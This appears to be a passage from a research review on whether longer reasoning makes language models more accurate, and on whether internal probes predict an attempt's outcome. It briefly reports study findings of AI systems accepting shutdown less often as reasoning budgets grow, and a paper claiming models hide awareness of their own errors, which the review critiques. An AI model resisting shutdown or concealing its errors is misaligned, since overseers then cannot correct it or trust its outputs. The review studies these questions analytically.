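Matching on the plan also removes part of the effect that longer thinking might have, because the plan takes shape while the model writes. A model that keeps thinking may replace a bad plan with a better one, or a good plan with a worse one, and same-plan pairs exclude both cases. Wang and Reid's result is good evidence that spending more words on a plan makes little difference, but it does not show that longer thinking has no effect.

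### Checking and restating

Wang and Reid also had a language model label the extra text in the longer attempts, without showing it which attempts were right. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when only the longer attempt was right than when only the shorter one was. In the distilled DeepSeek models, checking a step and testing a candidate answer were both more common when the longer attempt was the right one. Checking was also more common in such cases in independently trained reasoning models.

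Feng and colleagues' negative result for review doesn't contradict this, because review also includes restating and abandoning earlier work. The positive result for self-correction that Nyandwi and colleagues found within the same question also held for models that read images, at 15 points for the reasoning version and 6 for the ordinary one.

However, checking may not have caused those right answers. A model that has reached a sound solution has something worth checking, and the check will usually succeed. An experimenter would have to add or remove checks to find out whether they help.

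### Rewriting a trace without changing its steps

In another experiment, Wang and Reid took traces from four models on eight benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each trace in a terse and a wordy version with the same steps. They then hid the numbers, gave the model the question and one version, and had it complete the answer. The wordy version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 1 to 4 points.

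The count of 25 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and Reid counted a combination as positive if either of two methods for checking that the steps matched gave a positive difference. One method was a language-model judge, and the other was a classifier that works only on arithmetic and some algebra. Both methods apply to 20 combinations and only the judge applies to the other 12, so if each result were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the expected count would be 21. The judge alone gives a positive difference in 20 of the 32. The individual results also vary widely, from a loss of 21 points for one Qwen model on coin-flip puzzles to a gain of 28 for OLMo, a model from another family, on joining letters together.

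In a harsher test, Wang and Reid replaced every number with a placeholder, and the wordy version's advantage over the terse one roughly tripled on four mathematics benchmarks. They take this as evidence that the prose carries useful structure. But a terse version can be little more than a list of equations, so removing its numbers leaves almost nothing. This loss probably accounts for much of the increase.

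Padding gives a clearer test of length alone. Wang and Reid gave six models a terse solution to GSM8K problems, with or without fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, so extra length alone had little effect in this setting. Every model scored higher, by 2 to 25 points, with a solution of similar length that contained real reasoning than with the padded one. Replacing one correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points.

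None of the models wrote these texts as part of its own attempt. In a pilot test, a standard check against the model's own token probabilities rejected the first token of all 335 wordy rewrites. The results show how models use text that someone else supplies, which may differ from how they use their own.

### Choosing attempts with few failed steps

Feng and colleagues tried two interventions to test whether failed steps cause wrong answers. In one, they sampled 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition and at each GPQA-Diamond question. For each question, they kept the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction, which is the share of steps in abandoned branches. On AIME, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over choosing an attempt at random. Choosing the shortest attempt also helped most models, though generally by less.

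The experiment shows that the failed-step fraction is useful for picking an answer. The paper calls this causal evidence, but choosing among finished attempts doesn't change whether any of them is right, so a measure that only correlates with correctness would work just as well. The error bars come from resampling the attempts and not the 30 problems, so they understate how much the gain could vary on another competition.

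Picking one attempt out of 64 also makes the result sensitive to outliers. On 180 older competition problems, choosing the shortest attempt by a Qwen model gave zero accuracy. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained on those problems. Broken or nearly empty traces could have the same effect, since even one among the 64 would be the shortest and so would be chosen.

### Deleting failed branches

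The other intervention does change the attempts. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and used Claude 3.7 to find where failed branches began. They cut off each trace just after a failed branch and let the model continue from there eight times. They then did the same with the branch deleted, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

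| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model backtracks. The deletion experiment is better evidence than the selection experiment because it compares continuations of the same trace with and without the branch.

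However, deleting a failed branch changes both length and content, and replacing it with a summary only partly separates the two. A summary keeps the information that an approach failed but removes most of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, summaries gave nearly all the benefit of deletion, so the harm seems to come from the length or detail of the failed branch rather than from the information that it failed. For the first failed branch in gpt-oss-120B, summaries gave less than a fifth of the benefit. Summaries also add text to the trace that the model might never have written.

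A larger problem is that Feng and colleagues edited only traces that ended in wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success before it starts a branch that it will abandon. In half of its attempts, the branch yields useful information that raises the chance to 60%, and in the other half the branch misleads the model and the chance falls to zero. The average is still 30%, so these branches do no harm overall. But all the misled attempts end in wrong answers, compared with only 40% of the others. Among the wrong traces, the average chance of success after the branch is therefore 17%, and deleting the branch would raise it to 30%.

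That 13-point gain is about as large as the ones Feng and colleagues found. Their experiment shows that failed branches hurt many of the attempts that went wrong, but to find out whether such branches do harm on average, they would also have to delete them from traces that ended in right answers and see how often the model still succeeded.

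## What happens when reasoning length is assigned instead of observed?

When experimenters set how long a model reasons, more reasoning usually helps up to a point, even where the model's own longer attempts are less often correct. The clearest exceptions are questions designed to distract models and questions that have no answer.

These experiments try to measure the chance that model $m$ solves problem $i$ if someone sets its budget to $b$:

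$$R_{mi}(b) = P\big(\text{right} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{budget}=b)\big).$$

The "do" is standard notation in causal inference for a value that someone imposes from outside. Doubling the budget has the effect $R_{mi}(2b)-R_{mi}(b)$. The within-instance slope differs because it compares attempts that turned out long with ones that turned out short under the same budget.

The within-instance slope and the effect of assigning a length can have opposite signs. In the earlier invented example of good and bad plans, attempts with the good plan finish within 5,000 tokens and the rest need at least 9,000. Accuracy is 62% overall, and the within-instance slope is about −10 percentage points per thousand tokens. Suppose an evaluator now stops any attempt that reaches 6,000 tokens, which shortens the average attempt by 1,600. Accuracy falls to 54%, because the limit doesn't affect attempts with the good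 plan but turns the occasional success with a bad plan into a failure. Based on the slope, accuracy would have been expected to rise by about 17 points.

### Stopping a model, asking it and forcing it

The value of $R_{mi}(b)$ depends on how the experimenter imposes the budget. A surprise stop after $b$ tokens leaves the earlier text unchanged. An announced budget can change the model's plan from the first token. Forcing a model to continue adds text that it would not otherwise have written.

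In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened the traces of their s1 model with budget forcing, which blocks each attempt to stop thinking and adds the word "Wait". According to a later paper, *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), accuracy first rises and then falls as thinking gets longer, because extra thinking makes a model's answers more variable. If the answers follow a normal distribution centered at a distance $d$ from the right one, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the density at the right answer is proportional to $\frac{1}{\sigma}e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. As $\sigma$ grows, this density rises until $\sigma = d$ and then falls, so early gains could come from wider guessing. Zhou, Ling and colleagues, in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also report that returns shrink at larger budgets and that models abandon correct answers.

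Results are more favorable when the model is stopped without warning. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut finished traces at every tenth of their length, gave each piece back to the model and made it answer immediately. They tested five open models on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Full traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points over answering with no reasoning. Random tokens of the same length changed it by −4 to +4 points, and a trace from a different question by −18 to +3, so the gain came from the content of the traces. On GPQA-Diamond, however, 7–11% of questions went from right with no reasoning to wrong with the full trace.

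In the same data, longer traces were associated with lower accuracy, although seeing more of a trace generally helped. Ballon and colleagues say they could not adjust the correlation between length and accuracy for difficulty.

A tenth of a long trace has more tokens than a tenth of a short one, so these cuts don't correspond to a fixed budget. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) set the same token limit for every attempt, kept the answers of attempts that had finished by then, and made the others choose an option immediately. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048, 76.6% at 8,192, and 76.8% when left to finish. This curve estimates the average of $R_{mi}(b)$ over problems, and it shows no point where more tokens lower average accuracy.

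### Assigned budget and tokens used

A model told its reasoning budget may write more or less than that amount, and confused attempts run longer under any budget. In an invented example, half of a model's attempts at a problem are confused under either of two instructions.

| Attempt | Instruction | Thousands of tokens | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Think briefly | 2 | 80% |
| Clear | Think at length | 4 | 90% |
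| Confused | Think briefly | 6 | 20% |
| Confused | Think at length | 8 | 30% |

Telling the model to think at length raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. Yet a regression of accuracy on tokens used gives a slope of −11 points per thousand tokens, because the confused attempts are the longest. Random assignment puts equal shares of confused attempts in both groups, and sorting by tokens used removes that balance. Evaluators should therefore compare results by assigned reasoning length.

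Someone who wants the effect of length itself, rather than of the instruction, can treat the budget as an instrumental variable. This is something that changes length, is unrelated to confusion and other hidden causes, and has no other route to accuracy. The estimate divides the difference in accuracy by the difference in average length:

$$\frac{\bar y_{\text{long}}-\bar y_{\text{brief}}}{\bar x_{\text{long}}-\bar x_{\text{brief}}} = \frac{0.60-0.50}{6-4} = 0.05.$$

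The estimate of 5 percentage points per extra thousand tokens is correct in this example. If the effect differed among attempts, the estimate would be an average weighted toward the attempts whose length responds most to the instruction. That interpretation also requires that the instruction not shorten some attempts while lengthening others.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the instruction affects accuracy only through length. An instruction to think hard may also make a model more careful, or more likely to treat the question as a trick. If greater care accounted for 6 of the 10 points in the example, the true effect of length would be 2 points per thousand tokens, but the calculation would still give 5. The comparison by assigned budget doesn't need this assumption because it measures the instruction's total effect, which is also what an operator choosing a setting needs to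 know.

An instruction that barely changes length makes the problem worse. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B about limits ranging from 512 to 16,384 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, the median trace grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. If the wording alone raised accuracy by one point, the instrumental-variable calculation would divide that point by the 185 extra tokens, giving an estimated effect of more than 5 points per thousand tokens.

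### A preregistered test with unanswerable questions

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, used assigned reasoning length as an instrument in an experiment whose main analysis was preregistered. Seven models answered 45 questions under five instructions, five times each, for 7,875 responses. The instructions asked for a direct answer, up to three steps of reasoning, about seven steps, about fifteen steps, or reasoning with no limit. Thirty-one questions, such as forecasts of one-off events, had no determinable answer, and a response to these counted as correct if it chose "cannot be determined". The other 14 were arithmetic and probability questions.

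On the unanswerable questions, accuracy was 77.1% for direct answers, then 66.5%, 64.7%, 64.4% and 62.1% under the four reasoning instructions. On the ordinary questions, reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points on average. The main regression compares direct answers with the four reasoning instructions together. For a response from model $m$ to question $i$, the log-odds of success are

$$\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{long}+\beta_2\,\text{unanswerable}_i+\beta_3\,(\text{long}\times\text{unanswerable}_i)+\alpha_m+\gamma_m\,\text{long}+u_i.$$

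Here $\alpha_m$ and $u_i$ are random intercepts for models and questions, and $\gamma_m$ is a random slope for models. The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures how much worse the effect is on unanswerable questions. Its estimate was −0.69, and the probability that it was negative was 1.00 to two decimals. The fitted drop in accuracy on unanswerable questions was 17.3 points, with a 95% credible interval from 7.7 to 25.5.

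This regression has no random slope for questions, so it assumes that reasoning has the same effect on every unanswerable question for a given model. If the effect varies, the precision of $\beta_3$, like that of a between-instance slope, depends mainly on the number of questions, which is only 45. When a preregistered robustness check added the question slope, the estimate shrank to −0.47, with an interval from −1.03 to +0.15. The probability of a negative value fell to 0.935, just below the 0.95 that Bogdan had required of the main analysis. Because $\beta_3$ compares one set of questions with another, the version with both slopes better reflects how certain the result is.

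The experiment also provides less evidence about length than about whether to reason at all. More than 10 points of the drop came between direct answers and the shortest reasoning instruction. Going from three steps to fifteen added only another 2. The effect was strong in three Qwen2.5 models and uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while reasoning helped the small model Phi-3.5. Bogdan included no models trained specifically to reason at length.

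Replacing the assigned instruction with the number of steps models wrote changed the coefficient from negative to positive (+0.42). Counting steps by paragraph instead of by sentence made it negative again (−0.39). Using the assigned instruction as an instrument for the number of steps gave an estimate of −0.53. This estimate isn't independent support for the main result, because it rescales the same differences between instructions by the differences in steps. It also assumes that the instructions affect answers only through the number of steps. An instruction to reason step by step may suggest that the question has an answer, which would make "cannot be determined" less common however many steps the model wrote.

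### Larger budgets on distracting questions

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models worse. In the simplest, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always 2. In another, the model predicts a student's grade from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. In a third, it solves 200 logic puzzles by working out who has which property from a list of clues.

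They tested nine reasoning models available in mid-2025 under two main conditions. In the controlled condition, they assigned each model several reasoning budgets, except OpenAI's models, which they set to low, medium and high effort. In the natural condition, they set no budget, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. The natural condition is therefore an observational comparison of responses to the same problem. The two conditions often gave different results.

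| Task and model | Larger assigned budget | Longer attempts at the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4 | Worse | Worse |
| Counting with irrelevant numbers, Qwen3-32B | Better | Worse |
| Counting with irrelevant code, o3 | Better | No clear trend |
| Logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | Better overall | Worse |
| Logic puzzles, o3 | No clear trend | Worse |

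On the logic puzzles, when models chose their own reasoning length, longer attempts were less accurate for all nine models. With assigned budgets, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall. The paper's summary table classes the other five trends as noisy, though its main text describes a pronounced decline for DeepSeek-R1. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own length. But an attempt may also run longer because it went wrong early, as the wrong-start explanation predicts. Their reading of the traces fits that explanation, since the longest ones often tried to resolve contradictions and kept doubting earlier deductions.

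The counting results are better evidence that extra reasoning can reduce accuracy. As the assigned budget grew, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with irrelevant numbers in the prompt, and to about 80% with irrelevant code. In its traces, the model repeatedly returned to the distracting material. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such decline with irrelevant numbers under assigned budgets. But when it set its own reasoning length and the prompt contained five distractors, accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest attempts to 30% for its longest.

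Each point in the controlled graphs averages all the responses given under one assigned budget, according to the paper's appendix. The number of tokens used determines only where the point sits on the horizontal axis. A critic objected that some attempts run longer than others under the same budget, so confusion could be causing both the length and the errors. That would be a serious flaw if the graphs sorted individual attempts by tokens used, but they don't. The objection does hold for the natural condition, which removes differences between questions but not between attempts.

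But the controlled instructions changed more than length. They combined each budget with a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" and told the model to use all its thinking tokens. A model that has already counted two fruits must still fill the remaining budget, most obviously by reasoning about the distractors. Gema and colleagues therefore also told models that they need not use the whole budget. Claude models still got worse with irrelevant numbers. With irrelevant code, Claude Opus 4 declined less than before and Claude Sonnet 3.7 held steady, so the instruction to use every token probably explains part of the original effect.

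On the grade task, study hours correlated at 0.73 with students' real grades. As its reasoning budget grew, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding a few examples of students with their grades removed the decline for every model except o3-mini. Ordinary arithmetic benchmarks showed no decline, so the paper identifies conditions under which extra reasoning hurts, without suggesting that it usually does.

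Gema and colleagues also assigned reasoning budgets on 15 sets of questions about AI safety. When asked about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers without reasoning and 47% with the largest budgets. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 between its shortest and longest settings, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1. Gema and colleagues chose the shutdown questions for close analysis because they showed the clearest trends, while most of the other sets were flat or noisy. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is a good reason to run safety tests at several budgets, but weak evidence that reasoning generally makes models less willing to accept shutdown.

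### Finishing sooner and being right sooner

Asking a model to be brief can raise its accuracy under a token limit in two ways. The model may finish before the limit, or its unfinished reasoning may already point to a better answer. Carlon and colleagues separated these effects by running each question with and without such an instruction, stopping both attempts at the same token count and recording which had finished.

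Instructing Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize a usable early answer raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5% at 512 tokens. The share of attempts that had finished with the right answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Among pairs in which neither attempt had finished, accuracy was still 2.7 points higher with the instruction (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0), so it probably improved the unfinished reasoning as well. By 2,048 tokens, the overall advantage had shrunk to 1 point and was no longer clear.

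The comparison of unfinished attempts is not fully randomized, because the instruction affects which attempts are still running. An attempt still unfinished at 512 tokens despite a request to be concise may be going badly, in which case 2.7 points would understate the benefit. For this reason, Carlon and colleagues treat the comparison as a diagnostic.

Stating a token limit helped much less. Prompting Qwen with a limit and a request for concise reasoning shortened its typical trace by 12–17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same stopping point. Stating the true stopping point was no better than stating a different one.

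OpenAI's gpt-oss models have trained effort settings, and lower effort helped mostly because those attempts more often finished before the cutoff. Carlon and colleagues let a low- or medium-effort attempt finish, then stopped a high-effort attempt at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. This comparison favors lower effort because the cutoff is set where the lower-effort attempt finishes. With a fixed cutoff of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort attempt had finished. Where neither had finished, no difference was distinguishable from zero.

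High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish. Lower effort also produced more extreme errors. In 21–36% of completed lower-effort answers, the correct option received a probability below one in ten thousand, compared with 0.2–12% for high-effort attempts stopped at the same length. An operator with a tight deadline might therefore choose lower effort for its accuracy but should be careful about relying on its confidence.

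### Continuing a trace or starting afresh

A partial trace may contain progress that the model would struggle to reproduce, or it may only represent tokens that a fresh attempt could spend equally well. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this with two small open models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, on 89 problems from MATH. That makes 178 pairs of problem and model. The procedure for each pair was as follows:

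1. Let the model write one trace of up to 16,384 tokens.
2. Cut the trace at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens. From each point $t$, sample four continuations with 1,024 more reasoning tokens and record the share that succeed, $\hat p(t)$.
3. Separately, start the problem afresh four times at each of four budgets, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. This gives an estimate of the success rate $R(b)$ for that problem and model.
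4. Subtract the success rate of a fresh start with the same total number of tokens: $\hat p(t)-\hat R(t+1{,}024)$.

Without a comparison with fresh attempts, the effect of a token limit can look like a breakthrough. Suppose a problem takes about 3,000 tokens to solve. Continuations limited to 1,024 tokens will fail from every early point and begin to succeed once the trace contains the first 2,000 tokens of work. An observer might conclude that the model had an insight at that point, although a fresh attempt with 3,000 tokens would do just as well.

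Bulut counted a trace as having special value if at least three-quarters of its continuations succeeded, the advantage over a fresh start was at least 50 percentage points, and fresh starts with 4,096 tokens did not solve the problem. Only 1 of the 178 pairs qualified. This count makes such cases look rarer than they are, because 84 pairs remained unsolved and the models solved another 43 from the first 16 tokens of their traces, which left at most 51 pairs where a later breakthrough could have counted. With four attempts per point, the test could also easily miss a moderate advantage.

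Partial traces did save tokens. For 13 of Ministral's problems, continuations passed the three-quarters threshold only at the last cut. In the nine that could be compared at exactly equal total tokens, continuing always beat starting afresh, by a median of 31 points. But fresh starts with the largest budget reached the threshold in 11 of the 13, so the earlier reasoning mostly reduced the tokens needed for success and was seldom required for it.

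Bulut selected those 13 traces because their continuations had succeeded, so the comparison is between good partial traces and average fresh starts. It does not show that continuing is better for a typical trace, and it does not test the wrong-start explanation. Testing that explanation would require the same comparison on traces that are going badly, where a fresh start could help most.

In the fresh starts, the effect of the budget also depended on the model. On the later set of problems, excluding those solved almost at once, Ministral solved 0% with 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192, so a short budget was its main obstacle. Gemma's share stayed between 10% and 12%, with no overall gain from the larger budgets. Averaging the two models would hide this difference, because it would show success rising to roughly 45%.

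## Do signals inside a trace reveal how that attempt will end, or only how hard the problem is?

An operator who could tell early that an attempt was going to fail could stop it and start again. Several studies report that signals inside a model predict the outcome of an attempt well, sometimes after only four tokens. But most of this predictive power comes from differences in difficulty between problems. The same signals are much worse at separating right from wrong attempts at a single problem, and they usually become informative about the attempt itself only near its end.

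Researchers take these signals from two places. As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a hidden state $h$, usually by logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{right})}{1-p(\text{right})} = w\cdot h + b.$$

To fit $w$ and $b$, a researcher runs the model on many problems, grades the answers and saves the hidden states. The model doesn't change. Token-level certainty, which needs no fitting, measures how strongly the model favors its most likely next token over the alternatives, averaged over all or part of the trace.

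### Why a pooled AUROC mostly compares different problems

Most studies of these signals report an AUROC. It is calculated by pairing every right attempt with every wrong attempt and finding the fraction of pairs in which the right one has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Some of these pairs come from the same problem and the rest from different problems. If problem $i$ has $r_i$ right attempts and $f_i$ wrong ones, the share of pairs from the same problem is

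$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i r_i f_i}{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)\left(\sum_i f_i\right)},$$

and the pooled AUROC is the weighted average

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{between}}.$$

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so all same-problem pairs are ties and $A_{\text{within}}$ is exactly 0.5. $A_{\text{between}}$ can still be close to 1.

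*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One response to the second question is right, and all ten have a score of 0. Pairing each right response with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. The right response has the higher score in 81 pairs and the lower score in one. The other 18 pairs, where both responses are to the same question, are ties and count as half each. The pooled AUROC is therefore $(81+9)/100 = 0.9$, but within each question it is 0.5, so the score doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same question.

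In real evaluations, $\lambda$ is much smaller than the 0.18 in this example. With equal numbers of attempts at each of $P$ problems and pass rates $p_i$ that average $\bar p$,

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{P}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} \le \frac{1}{P}.$$

The two sides are equal only if all the problems are equally hard. On a benchmark of 100 problems, at most 1% of the pairs come from the same problem. Improving a score from chance to perfect at ranking attempts at the same problem, with nothing else changed, would raise its pooled AUROC by at most 0.005. Running more attempts at each problem doesn't raise the 1% limit, because the number of attempts cancels out of the formula. With one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and the AUROC is based only on comparisons between different problems.

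### Predictions from the first few tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B attempt 1,500 MATH problems once each, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. David interprets this as the model assessing its own chances early on.

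The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so the label "easy" or "hard" alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so its score reflects more than the label. But problems within each half still differ in difficulty, and the model attempted each only once, so the probe could still be detecting difficulty. David also stopped every attempt at 512 tokens, when 566 were still running. Many of the failures therefore probably ran out of tokens, which is more likely on hard problems.

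A probe can predict a model's success before the model writes anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on mathematics and programming tasks, and the probes predicted success much better than the question's length or wording did. The difficulty they detected was specific to the model and differed from what people found difficult, especially when the model reasoned at length. Using the probes to send each problem to one of several models matched the best model's accuracy on MATH at up to 70% lower cost.

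Probes on the question alone give every attempt at a problem the same score, so their within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe on the first few tokens of an attempt has to do better than these probes to show anything about the attempt.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models detect their own errors and conceal them. For a small Qwen model, a probe on the full trace had an AUROC of 0.95, and a probe on the first reasoning step had 0.79. A classifier that counted the words in that step reached only 0.59, and Yuan and colleagues take the difference between the two first-step scores as a measure of concealment. But the classifier used only the words of the first step, while the hidden state also depends on the problem statement, so the difference could come from the problem instead of anything the model hides.

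The paper does include a same-problem test of the full-trace probe, with five attempts at each of 50 problems. Only 13 to 24 of the problems, depending on the model, had both right and wrong attempts. In four ordinary models, wrong attempts had higher error scores on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match its table.) If the scores are roughly normal, these differences correspond to within-problem AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.69, far below 0.95. In a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model the difference was reversed, but with 14 problems it was not significant.

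Using the probe to choose among answers gave similar results. With twelve attempts per problem, the small Qwen model solved 88% of the problems at least once. A majority vote was right for 75%, the attempt with the best probe score for 62%, and a random attempt for 56%. For a larger Qwen model, choosing by probe score was no better than choosing at random.

### A probe tested on 256 attempts per problem

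Bulut, who compared continued traces with fresh starts, also measured how well one can predict an attempt's outcome without looking at the attempt. Using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 answers to 91,573 problems, Bulut scored each attempt by the pass rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there were only two attempts, so each attempt's score was whether the other had succeeded. The score's AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers report for probes.

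Scoring each attempt by the pass rate of the other attempts gives the worst possible ranking within a problem. If three of four attempts are right, the others' pass rate is 2/3 for each right attempt and 3/3 for the wrong one, so the wrong attempt always ranks first and the within-problem AUROC is 0. This has little effect on the pooled AUROC because so few of the pairs come from the same problem.

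Bulut then rebuilt David's four-token probe on public data from a distilled DeepSeek model that had attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. Bulut computed the pooled AUROC from eight attempts at every problem, and the within-problem AUROC from all 256 attempts at the 22 problems where outcomes varied enough. The table gives both at several points in the trace, with 95% intervals.

| Tokens written | All problems pooled | Same problem |
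|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 (0.735 to 0.919) | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |
| 16 | 0.586 (0.461 to 0.706) | 0.495 (0.467 to 0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 (0.422 to 0.702) | 0.525 (0.494 to 0.555) |
| 128 | 0.548 (0.425 to 0.664) | 0.515 (0.491 to 0.542) |
| 512 | 0.547 (0.428 to 0.656) | 0.497 (0.468 to 0.526) |

After four tokens, the probe matched the published result, but it ranked attempts at the same problem no better than chance. The within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points Bulut tested. By 16 tokens, the pooled AUROC had collapsed too. Bulut's explanation is that the earliest hidden states still carry information about the problem statement, which fades as the model writes.

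However, the reconstruction matches David's result only at the start. In David's experiment, the AUROC stayed around 0.8 for more than 100 tokens. The two studies used different models, and Bulut's probe had only 128 problems from which to learn difficulty, compared with 1,500 for David's. So the reconstruction shows that a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.84 without any information about the attempt, but it doesn't prove that David's probe lacked such information.

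A probe trained on pooled data might also miss a within-problem signal because differences between problems dominate its training. After seeing the main results, Bulut tested this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training the probe. The within-problem AUROC was still at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 at 32 tokens (0.522 to 0.588), and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

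Training a separate probe for each problem showed that this small signal comes from three of the 22 problems, which had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 after four tokens. The 0.78 is borderline, because with shuffled labels the best of the 22 probes sometimes reached 0.76. Together these three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In the two with the strongest signal, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. On the problems where the model failed most, the early tokens did not separate right from wrong attempts.

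Bulut's preregistered test used two small models. A baseline predicted success from the problem's official level, its topic, simple counts from its text, and which model was answering. Bulut then tested whether adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens improved the prediction. On 33 held-out attempts, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853. The interval for the improvement ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which includes both no improvement and nearly perfect prediction. The test found no early signal, but it was far too small to rule one out. The comparison with 256 attempts per problem is much better evidence.

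### Certainty early and late in the trace

Zhou and colleagues did the same kind of analysis for token-level certainty. They used five open models, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and GPQA-Diamond. Let $p_0 \ge p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_{19}$ be the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. They averaged four measures over each response:

| Measure | Formula for one token |
|---|---|
| Logit gap | $\log p_0 - \log p_{19}$ |
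| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{20}\sum_j \log p_j$ |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ |
| Maximum log probability | $\log p_0$ |

All four are higher when the model concentrates its probability on one token. Self-certainty rises because the other tokens then have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large.

On average, 99.05% of the right–wrong pairs came from different questions. The logit gap was higher for the right response in 80.1% of those pairs, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Because same-question pairs were so rare, they barely affected the pooled AUROC of 0.799. Pairs from different questions were easier to rank in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and the difference was statistically clear in 47.

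The within-question signal also varied between models. When averaged over questions instead of pairs, the logit gap's AUROC was 0.674 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Negative entropy and maximum log probability were close to chance for most models. The signal may be weak partly because certainty depends on the kind of token the model is writing. Digits, symbols and punctuation have higher certainty than ordinary words, so a response with more equations can look more certain whether or not it is right.

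Part of the advantage between questions comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which can't contribute to the within-question figure. Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of questions and calculated how often the one with higher average certainty was also the one the model answered correctly more often. For the logit gap, this rate was 0.740 on all questions and 0.666 on only the questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The average within-question AUROC was 0.615, and its difference from 0.666 was no longer statistically clear.

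Information about a question's difficulty appears earlier in a response than information that distinguishes it from other responses to the same question. The first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty about as well as the whole response did, but early certainty was near chance for ranking responses to the same question. The last few hundred tokens ranked those responses better than the full response did.

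Zhou and colleagues built a method around this difference. For each question, the model generates responses until 32 have high certainty in their first 1,000 tokens, or until there are 256 in total. Each response then votes for its answer, with more weight given to responses that have more certainty in their last 500 tokens. The method raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and cut token use by 82.4% compared with a plain majority vote over 256 responses.

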